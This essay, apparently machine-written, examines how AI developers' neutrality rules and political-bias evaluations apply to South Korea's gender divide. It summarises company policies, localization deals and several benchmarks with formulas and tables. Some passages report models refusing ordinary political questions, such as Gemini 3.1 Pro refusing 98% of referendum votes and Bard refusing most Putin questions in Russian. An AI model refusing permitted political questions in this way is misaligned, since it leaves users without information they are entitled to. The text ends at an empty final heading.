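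The Ideological Turing Test is the Anthropic standard best suited to Korea. Under it, Claude should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. The test doesn't depend on American categories. An answer that put young men's anger down to misogyny would fail, and so would one that reduced feminism to the insults on Megalia. People from both sides need to judge the description, because a developer can't tell on its own whether a 22-year-old conscript would recognise his own views in it.

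The table compares what the two companies ask for in situations that a Korean user might create.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The country has no shared view | Describe the significant views, with attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Try to represent several perspectives |
| The user asks what the model thinks about a moral dispute | Generally take no stance | Discuss the perspectives without giving an opinion |
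| The user asks for one side's case | Generally write it | Write the best case for most viewpoints |
| A business wants a one-sided product | Allow it, within OpenAI's usage policies | Allow it, within Anthropic's usage policy |

Under one of Anthropic's traits, Claude should not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", which complicates the third row. Claude would presumably write a speech for a student defending the gender ministry in a school debate, but not ten thousand versions of it for a party to use with voters. The word "unduly" leaves Claude to judge many cases in between.

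The companies also differ on rights. OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for violations of fundamental human rights. The University of Oxford points out that Claude's current constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration. The current constitution includes some of the same protections under other names, such as equal treatment. The difference probably matters little for the Korean question, since women who object to unequal pay and men who object to the draft both appeal to equality.

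### Google, Meta, xAI and Naver

In 2024, Google restricted which election questions Gemini would answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides. In Korea's debate over gender, presenting only two sides could leave out the many people who think society treats the sexes about equally well.

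xAI's published instructions for Grok 4, from July 2025, told the model to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Plenty of Koreans would share that suspicion, but it gives a model no way of telling which account of the pay gap to believe. Naver, the Korean search company, adopted AI ethics principles in 2021 that include respect for diversity and a commitment against unfair discrimination. Both camps could sign up to that, because each believes that its own members are the ones facing discrimination.

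### Adapting to a country

None of this covers how far a company may change an assistant for a particular country. OpenAI has addressed that question because it is working with governments that want their own versions of its models. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) says that AI needs to reflect local "cultural norms and values". It also says that in consumer products OpenAI itself provides, such as ChatGPT, localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

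This is a useful rule for a divided country. It would stop OpenAI from producing a Korean ChatGPT that left out the OECD's explanation of the pay gap because young men disliked it, or one that left out conscription because young women thought it irrelevant. But it also preserves whatever balance the model already has. If the usual answer on Korean gender politics leaves out conscription, OpenAI couldn't add it only in the Korean version and would have to correct the answer everywhere.

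The rule may also have a gap. Under the Model Spec, localization can't override any principle above the guideline level unless the law requires it. The objectivity rule is above that level, but the rule against avoiding sensitive topics is only a guideline. Read literally, the Model Spec would therefore allow a localized ChatGPT to decline to discuss gender politics as long as it didn't distort the subject. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, since under a separate rule against steering users, refusing to engage with controversial topics counts as steering.

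When the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. It makes a similar promise about any information it adds.

### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the same day, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a much more political adaptation. OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI company, on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the Emirati government would use it. The companies were still working out the details, and one person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother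 and national security adviser.

The claim about the political line comes from one unnamed person and describes a hope, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to it. But it shows how easily "local values" can come to mean the values of whoever is negotiating with the company. Emiratis who disagree with the monarchy are also local, but they have no part in the negotiations.

OpenAI's stated limits would only partly prevent this. The promise about the balance of facts covers its own consumer products, and a special version for a government seems to fall outside it. Developers can override the objectivity rule, which is a default. That leaves OpenAI's red lines, which apply to every deployment and forbid uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes". A chatbot that praised the monarchy's policies to civil servants might not cross any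 of them.

Ordinary users in the UAE were to keep the global ChatGPT, with changes where Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti gives the hypothetical case of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone asking about gay rights might see a message that the request violates the law. Such a message is more honest than a quietly altered answer, though the user still doesn't get the information.

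### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that American federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires truthful answers to factual questions and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into their contracts, get documentation from vendors, and make sure users could report answers that broke the principles.

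Both principles sound acceptable to almost anyone, but the order's examples are disputed. They single out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and list "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Many American conservatives would agree with that description, while many liberals would say that the order is partisan even though it requires neutrality. In Korea, the nearest equivalent to systemic racism is structural sexism, which is what the two camps are arguing about. If a developer applied the order's approach to Korean questions, its model would treat one side's main claim as dogma from the start.

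The order covers federal purchases, so a company can sell the US government one configuration of a model and offer the South Korean government another. A company may still prefer to train one model for everybody, in which case American procurement rules could influence answers in Korean.

### Korean law and a state-backed chatbot

South Korea's election law bans realistic AI-generated video, images and audio for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Both provisions are about deception over what is real or who is speaking, which is a different problem from a slanted text answer about the pay gap from a chatbot that is open about being one.

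The government may soon face that problem as a provider. In July 2026 it promised a free homegrown chatbot before the end of the year to reduce reliance on foreign platforms and narrow the digital divide, according to CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). A Korean developer is more likely than an American one to know why the 1999 ruling on veterans' bonus points still makes people angry. But whoever writes the chatbot's instructions will still have to decide which side's account it gives.

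If a ministry writes the chatbot's instructions, the answers could change with elections. A chatbot that followed the government's position would have denied structural sexism under Yoon and might raise discrimination against men under Lee, without any change in the pay data. If the company that builds the chatbot wrote the instructions, the president would have less direct control over the answers, but the company would still depend on the state for the contract. An independent board with members from both camps would be safer if it published the instructions and every later change to them, so Koreans could see whether a new government had rewritten the answers.

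## Tests in which one model grades another's political answers

A developer's published instructions describe how its model should answer, but the model may still answer differently. Checking this means reading thousands of answers, which takes people a long time, so developers often have another language model, called a grader model, score them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of this kind in late 2025.

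### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic gives the model under test two requests on one topic from opposing political sides. An invented Korean pair might ask for persuasive essays for and against abolishing the gender ministry. The model answers each request separately, and the grader then judges both answers using written criteria. The main criterion is even-handedness, meaning that both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, for example with an "although", and whether the model refused. Anthropic averages the results and counts every pair equally, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic.

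The November 2025 test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task from evaluating evidence to telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing perspectives | Refusals | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
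| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Two competitors finished slightly ahead of its own models, which counts against the suspicion that a Claude grader favours Claude. The comparison is still uneven, because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, while Gemini, which came top, and GPT-5 had no system prompt. The figures for opposing perspectives are harder to interpret, because a student who wants a speech defending the ministry may not want half of it to argue for abolition, while someone who asks whether the ministry should exist needs both sides.

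The grader compares the two answers with each other, not with an independent account of the dispute, so both essays on the ministry could pass even if they showed equally little knowledge of Korean politics.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on the same number of pairs, without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. If each pair either passes or fails, the number of failures fell from about 69 to about 23. The gain came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

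In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for three newer models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used, what graded them or the margin of error. It ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet and Haiku, and a judge model from outside Anthropic passed each on 34 to 36 of them. This only weakly confirms Anthropic's score, since even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

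Most people who talk to Claude about politics also make different requests from those in the test. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but people asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the political share was about 10% on Election Day, and that most people who asked about the election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Requests for persuasive essays and partisan jokes expose a political lean well, but a model could handle them well and still choose its facts badly when someone asks an ordinary question about the pay gap.

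### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts that includes more ordinary questions. Each of its 100 topics has five versions: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. Charged prompts use strongly loaded political or emotional language. In the neutral prompt on motherhood, for example, the user asks whether young mothers are happy, while in the charged conservative one the user calls young women "brainwashed" for seeing children as a curse.

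The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint on political grounds, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** the answer repeats and amplifies the user's slant.
- **Personal political expression:** the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** the answer stresses one legitimate view and neglects others, although the user didn't ask for one side.
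- **Political refusal:** the model declines a political question without a valid reason.

Suppose a young Korean man asks why he should care about women's pay after the state stole eighteen months of his life. An assistant would escalate if it replied that feminists had robbed his whole generation. It would invalidate him if it put "sacrifice" in scare quotes when describing his service, and its coverage would be asymmetric if it explained conscription at length but said nothing about how employers treat mothers.

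Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret without another score to compare it with. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. These scores date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

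OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If political exchanges made up 5.75% of the traffic, as they did on Claude in the United States, that rate would be up to about 0.17%. This is still low, but the estimate depends on the same grader being right.

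### What agreement between graders shows

Anthropic checked its grader by having other models score some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people.

High agreement is easier to reach when nearly every answer passes. Suppose that two graders each pass 90% of pairs and pick the failures at random. Both will pass 81% of pairs and both will fail 1%, so they will agree on 82% of pairs without reading any of them. To see how much better than chance 92% is, divide the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

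(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

On that assumption, the graders' agreement was a little over halfway between chance and perfect. The exact figure depends on how many pairs each grader passed.

Two graders can also agree and both be wrong. If both lacked information about the 1999 ruling on veterans' bonus points, both would approve an account of young men's grievances that left it out. The graders were probably trained on much of the same text, and Anthropic gave them the same criteria, so one is hardly an independent check on the other. To show that a score is valid, a developer would have to compare it with something other than another model's score, such as fairness ratings from readers on each side.

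The lower human figure may reflect real disagreement about whether a pair of answers is fair, for example between a progressive and a conservative. Results from a test of political fairness should include that disagreement, which is hidden when a grader always gives the same verdict. But the raters may also just have been careless, and we can't tell which explanation is right from an agreement rate of 85%.

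When Anthropic compared the two graders on 250 prompts, they differed most over Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, while Claude failed it. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one argued its case much better. Anyone who regards polite deflection as a refusal will agree with Claude's grades on the first kind of pair. But both graders used the same written criteria, which evidently allowed two interpretations of "even-handed".

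### From American questions to other countries

Anthropic's test was mainly about American politics, and the company says it did not assess how models perform in international contexts. OpenAI also began with American English, and it took its topics from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as gender roles. But OpenAI says early results indicate that the main axes of bias are consistent across regions, and that this suggests its framework "generalizes globally". It published no regional scores with that statement and named no countries or languages. Neither company offers evidence about Korea, although OpenAI's claim would cover it.

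OpenAI is probably right that the axes carry over to other countries, since an assistant anywhere can volunteer opinions, inflame a user or refuse to answer. But the claim doesn't cover the harder problem of applying them. To spot asymmetric coverage, a grader has to know which views are missing. The reader who noticed that Global Voices had left out military service knew what to look for, but a grader working from American reference answers might not.

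### A test built on German and Dutch parties

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, built a test for countries with many parties. It uses material from Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, two official questionnaires that help German and Dutch voters compare parties before an election. Each party states whether it agrees with a policy proposal and explains why, so researchers can check a model's answer against that record. The 485 items come from the 2025 national elections and cover seven German and eight Dutch parties.

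In the basic version, a model receives a short passage about a party's position and must state that position briefly. The researchers altered the passage in five ways. The table gives the average scores of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash) on the German items.

| Evidence given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| A passage that states the party's position clearly | 97% |
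| The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | within one point of 97% |
| A passage with the opposite position, taken from a distant party | within one point of 97% |
| No passage | 86% |
| A passage rewritten to hide the party's position | 85% |
| The original passage and another that contradicts it | 80% |

To choose the contradictory passages, Peters and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of parties P and Q:

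D(P, Q) = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here N is the number of proposals on which both parties took a position, and pᵢ and qᵢ are their positions on proposal i, with 1 for agreement, 0.5 for neutrality and 0 for disagreement. Two parties that take the same position on three proposals and opposite sides on a fourth are 0.25 apart. The researchers took the contradictory passage from the closest party that held the opposite view, to make the conflict believable.

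Three smaller models from other companies judged each answer by majority vote on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it added unsupported claims or expressed doubt. The score combines how faithful the answer was to the evidence, how impartial it was, and whether it sounded as certain as the evidence allowed.

In Germany, Claude scored 91.8% overall, GPT-5.4 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%, but the models failed in different ways. When there was no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually admitted that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Claude's remembered answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time and Qwen's 79%. Peters and colleagues count these answers as failures. A voter might welcome a correct answer with a warning, but cannot tell which remembered answers are wrong, and parties can change their positions after a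 model's training ends.

Contradictory evidence caused a more serious failure. On the German items, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often reported whichever position came first as the party's view. Claude tended to mention both positions without covering either fully. The preference for the first passage did not appear in the Dutch results, so it may not be general.

The models rarely praised or condemned a party, and impartiality scores averaged 98%. Their main weakness on impartiality was softening the parties' language. On the German items, the amount of softening varied considerably by party, and the models softened the far-right AfD's language most. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", GPT-5.4 softened less and the AfD's results improved most. Asking for answers in English also narrowed the gaps between German parties considerably. On the Dutch items, only the switch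 to English had a similar effect, and it was half as strong. If a party's name changes how a model summarises the same passage, the model is relying on what it has learned about the party as well as on the passage.

The amount of softening is much less certain than the differences between parties. Before the test, a Gemini model had rewritten every party's explanation into four to six sentences. It padded short explanations with rhetorical emphasis, and intensifying words became about twice as common. A model's brief, calmer summary may therefore have been closer to the party's original words than the rewritten passage was. The party differences persisted when Peters and colleagues compared passages that the rewriting had lengthened by similar amounts. But the same Gemini model was one of the three judges, and no humans checked the panel's verdicts.

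The judges agreed least about softening. Across all the impartiality questions, they were unanimous 93% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another measure, designed for cases where nearly everything passes, was about 0.95.

A Korean version of this test could check whether a model accurately reports what each party wants to do with the gender ministry. It would be a much weaker test of whether the model describes the wider dispute fairly, because Korean men and women who vote for the same party often disagree about it.

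### Different tests, different leanings

Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz that places people on a political map, to measure how models lean. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared it with political questions from established academic surveys of people's values. They tested 11 models, all now old, with 30 wordings of each statement. Some of the wordings reversed its political meaning, so a model that agreed with everything would not look partisan. The measure of bias was

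bias = [(A_R − D_R) − (A_L − D_L)] / 2

where A_R and D_R are the shares of answers that agree and disagree with right-wing statements, and A_L and D_L are the same shares for left-wing ones. It runs from −1 for a model that always takes the left-wing side to 1 for one that always takes the right-wing side. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, and changes of wording often shifted the results. Models trained to follow instructions still generally leaned left.

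*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found a larger discrepancy in newer models. Barmettler gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire on policy proposals that 184 elected members of parliament had also answered, and the models generally agreed most with parties on the left. He then gave leading models official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. The eight whose votes he analysed mostly sided with the centre. On the questionnaire, these eight were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they were 22 points closer to Die Mitte.

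Barmettler thinks models behave more cautiously when they face a concrete decision. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that part of the difference could arise because the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two. The referendums had also already taken place, and each prompt included the title and date. GPT-5.4's votes matched the Swiss public's in 47 of 48 cases, so some of them may have come from results in its training data. This would make the model look centrist wherever the public had sided with the centre.

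Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A left-right scale would not show this tendency to vote no. A Korean model with the same tendency might oppose both abolishing the gender ministry and restoring veterans' bonus points, and its average score would look balanced even though it had taken a side on each issue.

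Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the political content they were given. Barmettler used official texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4's answers were 98% consistent across the four languages, but Mistral's were 50% consistent.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Barmettler had to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro from the main referendum analysis because it refused 98% of the time when given short German summaries and told to vote. In Anthropic's 2025 test, no model refused more than 9% of requests. Barmettler also cites research in which Google's earlier chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English. A low refusal rate on English essay requests therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will answer when someone in Seoul asks, in Korean, whether society is structurally unfair to women.

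## How models handle Korean political content

The most detailed figures on how models handle Korean politics come from *Polar* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Seoul National University tested 38 models on statements drawn from Korean and American party politics. All 38 are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the files and anyone can run them.

### How Polar measures a leaning

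Each item in Polar is the opening of a sentence with three possible endings. One American item is about what a modern framework for labour should be designed to do. In the left-wing ending, it should raise wages and restore collective bargaining. In the right-wing ending, it should loosen outdated rules to give workers more flexibility. In the third, it should organise the labels on storage boxes.

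The political endings come from real statements, mainly from the Manifesto Project, a database of sentences from party programmes that human coders have sorted by policy area and direction. Kim and colleagues added press releases, policy briefs and news articles. They removed politicians' names, slogans and figures so that a model would have to choose between positions rather than recognise a party. This left 1,004 American items and 1,009 Korean ones. GPT-5.5 translated each item into the other language, and the researchers checked the translations, making 4,026 items in total.

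The model doesn't write anything in this test. The researchers give it the opening followed by each ending in turn, and record how probable the model finds the words:

score = (1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | everything before wₜ)

Here wₜ is the ending's t-th token (a word or piece of a word) and T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T stops long endings from losing merely because they are long. Kim and colleagues then compare the two political endings. If p1 is the share of items on which the left-wing or progressive ending scores higher, and p2 the share on which the right-wing or conservative one does,

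position = p2 − p1

On a scale from −1 to 1, a model that prefers the left-wing ending on 60% of items and the right-wing ending on 40% has a position of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

A model that understood nothing would also land near zero, and the storage boxes are there to catch it. A second score, LMS, is the percentage of items on which the model does not rank the unrelated ending first. The combined score is

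ICAT = LMS × (1 − |position|)

so a model that picks the unrelated ending 20% of the time and has a position of −0.2 gets 80 × 0.8 = 64. One that chose among the three endings at random would look perfectly balanced, but its LMS would be only about 67.

### Left on American content, near the centre on Korean content

On American content, all 38 models scored left of centre on economics and progressive on social and cultural questions. On Korean content, their scores clustered around zero, with some on either side. The table gives the models' average position in each category.

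| Category | Korean content, in Korean | Korean content, in English | US content, in English | US content, in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market economy | 0.18 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Trade and energy | 0.01 | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Labour | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| Welfare state | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.43 | −0.18 |
| Law and order | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Gender, minorities and equality | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.32 | −0.21 |
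| International relations | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Defence and security | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

On Korean gender and minority issues the average is 0.07, which is very slightly conservative. The average model preferred the conservative ending on about 67 of the 125 items and the progressive one on about 58. A model choosing at random would score between −0.18 and 0.18 about 95% of the time, so 0.07 is weak evidence of any lean. Averaging across 38 models doesn't strengthen the evidence much, because they were all tested on the same items. The American figure of −0.32 is a much larger lean, with the average model preferring the progressive ending about twice as often as the conservative one.

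A score of zero means only that a model assigns the higher probability to one side's statements as often as to the other's. If American conservatives word their statements more harshly than Korean conservatives do, or in ways that are rarer in the training data, the American score will be further left even when the model handles both countries the same way. The scores therefore don't show that these models treat Koreans more fairly than Americans.

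### Leanings that cancel out

The Korean averages also look calmer than the models are. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has an overall economic position of 0.00 on Korean content. But its positions in the four economic categories are 0.29 on the market economy, 0.02 on trade and energy, −0.23 on labour and −0.10 on welfare. It prefers business-friendly statements about corporate tax and union-friendly statements about wages, and the two leanings cancel when averaged. To deal with this, Kim and colleagues compute the balance part of ICAT separately for each category and only then average it:

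(0.71 + 0.98 + 0.77 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.84

The overall position of 0.00 would have given the model a perfect 1.

The same thing can happen inside a category, where the combined score can't correct for it. The Korean gender category covers gender quotas, discrimination and women's employment, but also migrants, North Korean defectors, jobs for disabled people and sexual minorities. A model could prefer the conservative ending on every quota item and the progressive ending on every disability item and still score near zero. Polar also puts some issues that young men and women argue about in other categories, such as the wage gap under labour and troop reduction under defence. To score the Korean gender dispute, someone would have to pull the relevant items from several categories and score them again.

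### Korean-made models

Polar includes 23 global models and 15 Korean-specialised ones, which one might expect to know the local arguments better. On American content the two groups hardly differ, with an average gap of 0.03 per category, perhaps because many of the Korean models started as global models that Korean companies trained further. On Korean content the average gap is 0.10. Global models lean clearly right on the market economy, at 0.25, compared with 0.07 for the Korean-specialised group. On gender and minorities, global models score 0.10 and Korean-specialised models score 0.02.

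The group averages are a poor guide to any particular Korean model, though. Korean-specialised models have both the most progressive and the most conservative scores on Korean gender items. SK Telecom's A.X-4.0 and the older ko-gpt-trinity are the most progressive, both at −0.18, and the smallest version of LG's EXAONE 4.0 is the most conservative, at 0.26. That EXAONE model also chose the unrelated ending on a quarter of the gender items, so its score may reflect poor comprehension more than politics. Poor comprehension doesn't explain SOLAR-10.7B's score of 0.23, because that model almost never chose the unrelated ending. Naver's two small models scored 0.01 and 0.10. The Korean government therefore couldn't assume that its promised homegrown chatbot would be balanced on gender just because a Korean company had trained it.

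### The same content in another language

Kim and colleagues use "presentation language" for the language in which political content is presented to a model, whichever country the content comes from. It affects the scores considerably. Korean statements about the market economy average 0.18 in Korean and −0.16 in English, which means the typical model preferred the right-wing ending on 59% of items in Korean and 42% in English. Across the whole economic axis, Korean content moved from 0.01 to −0.20 when translated into English, and American content moved from −0.28 to −0.16 when translated into Korean.

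In all eight categories, and for both countries' content, the English version is further left than the Korean one, though only slightly for American trade and energy. GPT-5.5 giving everything it translated a progressive tone would not explain this, because translated items would then lean further left in both directions, and the American items moved right when translated into Korean. Kim and colleagues suggest that each language brings different linguistic and cultural cues, which is plausible, although they did not test it. The German party test also found a language effect when it asked for answers in English, and *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that rates of bias on disputed topics vary with whether the question is in Korean, Chinese, Japanese or English.

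Gender is a partial exception because most of the gap comes from what the statements are about, whereas language accounts for somewhat more than half of the gap on the economic axis. American gender items score −0.32 in English and Korean ones score 0.07 in Korean, a gap of 0.39. Changing only the language moves the score by 0.11 for the American items and 0.08 for the Korean ones, while changing only the content moves it by about 0.3 in either language. A shift of 0.08 on 125 items means a model changes its preference on about five of them. A Korean who switches from Korean to English might therefore notice a different lean on corporate tax, but Polar gives little reason to expect one on gender quotas.

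### From sentence endings to answers

These findings do not directly show how ChatGPT answers a person in Seoul. Polar requires the probability of every token, and closed assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini return only finished text, so Kim and colleagues had to leave them out. The largest model they tested has 72 billion parameters, and many of the others have fewer than ten billion.

The scores also reflect which endings a model rates as likelier, not how it answers questions. More than a dozen of the 38 models are base models, which nobody has trained to respond to users. Even a chat model that assigns a higher probability to "abolish quotas" than to "extend quotas" might set out both cases very well when somebody asks about quotas, because its developer trained it to. A model with a position of zero could still give partisan answers. Kim and colleagues warn against reading the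 scores as beliefs.

Polar is more useful as an early warning. If a model's raw preferences lean heavily one way on Korean labour law, a developer has reason to check whether its finished answers do too. Polar is also the only one of these tests that uses the same items in both languages to show that an American result can't substitute for a Korean one.

### Simulated Korean voters

Researchers can also test a model for political bias by asking it to vote. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) had language models vote on behalf of 5,000 imaginary voters. Each voter got an age, sex, province, education level and marital status from the 2020 census, then a political orientation based on how similar people had answered the Korean General Social Survey. Kang adjusted the orientations to match Gallup Korea's long-run figures of 26% conservative,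 48% moderate and 26% progressive. A model then read the voter's profile and a description of the election, in Korean, and returned a vote with a short justification.

Kang's study used four open-weight models and covered three presidential elections, two parliamentary elections and one set of local elections between 2017 and 2025. Kang set aside the 2022 local elections to test a method of correcting the results.

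In the first runs, 97% of the moderates voted for progressive candidates. Kang then rewrote the prompt so that it named the parties each orientation tends to like, described moderates as people who had voted for both camps, and told the model not to judge from an AI's point of view. To see how much this helped, Kang compared it with a minimal prompt that simply told the model to pretend to be a Korean voter with certain demographics. These are the averages for two models, Qwen3 and EXAONE, over five elections:

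| Prompt | Moderates voting progressive | Average error in vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 82% | 36.8 points |
| Full, with the instructions against bias | 59% | 7.1 points |

The improvement is large, but it comes partly from the rewritten prompt, which practically instructs moderates to split evenly. It also isn't obvious that 59% is too high, since the Democratic Party won four of those five elections and real moderates may well have leaned its way.

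With the minimal prompt, Qwen3's moderates voted progressive 98% of the time in 2022 and 2% of the time in 2024. A steady lean to the left would not produce that change, so "progressive bias" may not be the best name for the original problem. The model seems to give the same answer for everyone whose profile doesn't determine the vote, and something about the scenario seems to determine which answer it gives. This would be a serious fault in an assistant answering a contested question, because people in an almost evenly divided country would hear one side nearly every time.

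The direction of the error also depended on the model. For the 2025 presidential election, Qwen3 gave Lee Jae-myung 61.3% when he got 49.4%, and EXAONE gave the conservative Kim Moon-soo 58.4% when he got 41.2%. Kang reports these as errors of 11.8 and 17.2 points. They are somewhat inflated, because the simulation left out Lee Jun-seok, who took 8.3%, and so divided his share among the remaining candidates. If we count only the votes for the two main candidates, Lee Jae-myung's real share was 54.5% and Kim Moon-soo's 45.5%, which reduces the errors to about 7 and 13 points. The errors are still in opposite directions, so someone who tested only one of these models could have concluded that AI in general favours the Korean left, or that it favours the right.

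Smaller candidates did badly in Qwen3's simulation of the 2017 election. The centrist Ahn Cheol-soo got 0.9% of the simulated vote, compared with 21.4% of the real one. Kang rewrote the scenario to list Ahn first, describe his pledges as fully as those of the two leading candidates and present the race as a three-way contest. Ahn's simulated share rose to 18.8%, though the new scenario used only information that was public before the election. The study's most practical lesson for anyone writing a balanced answer is probably that when a prompt treats two camps as the real contest, a model's answers may hardly reflect a third position. Many Koreans hold such a position on gender.

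### The gap between young men and women in the simulation

In the 2022 exit poll, Yoon's share of the vote was 24.9 points higher among men in their twenties than among women of that age. The two best simulations of that election, by Qwen3 and EXAONE, produced gaps of only 6.0 to 6.8 points. In the 2025 exit poll, Lee Jun-seok received 37.2% of the vote among men in their twenties and 10.3% among women of that age. The simulations again predicted the direction of the gap correctly but not its size.

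The small difference between simulated young men and women may be due as much to the set-up as to the models' poor grasp of how divided young Koreans are. The survey answers behind the voters' orientations go back to 2003, long before the present split. Kang also gave each voter five beliefs, on government responsibility, the economy, social questions in general, national pride and reunification, but none was specifically about feminism, quotas or conscription. If a model has to infer views on those issues from the words "male, 24, moderate", it is understandable that the resulting voter is not very different from "female, 24, moderate".

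Still, an assistant often knows less than that about its user. These results suggest it could be badly wrong if it guessed someone's view of the gender ministry from their age and sex. The study doesn't measure how well a model explains either side's case, since the models were voting in character. A model could misjudge how a 24-year-old man would vote and still describe his complaint about the draft in terms he would accept. Kang also leaves open whether the same simulation in English would lean differently.

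### Advice to mothers and fathers

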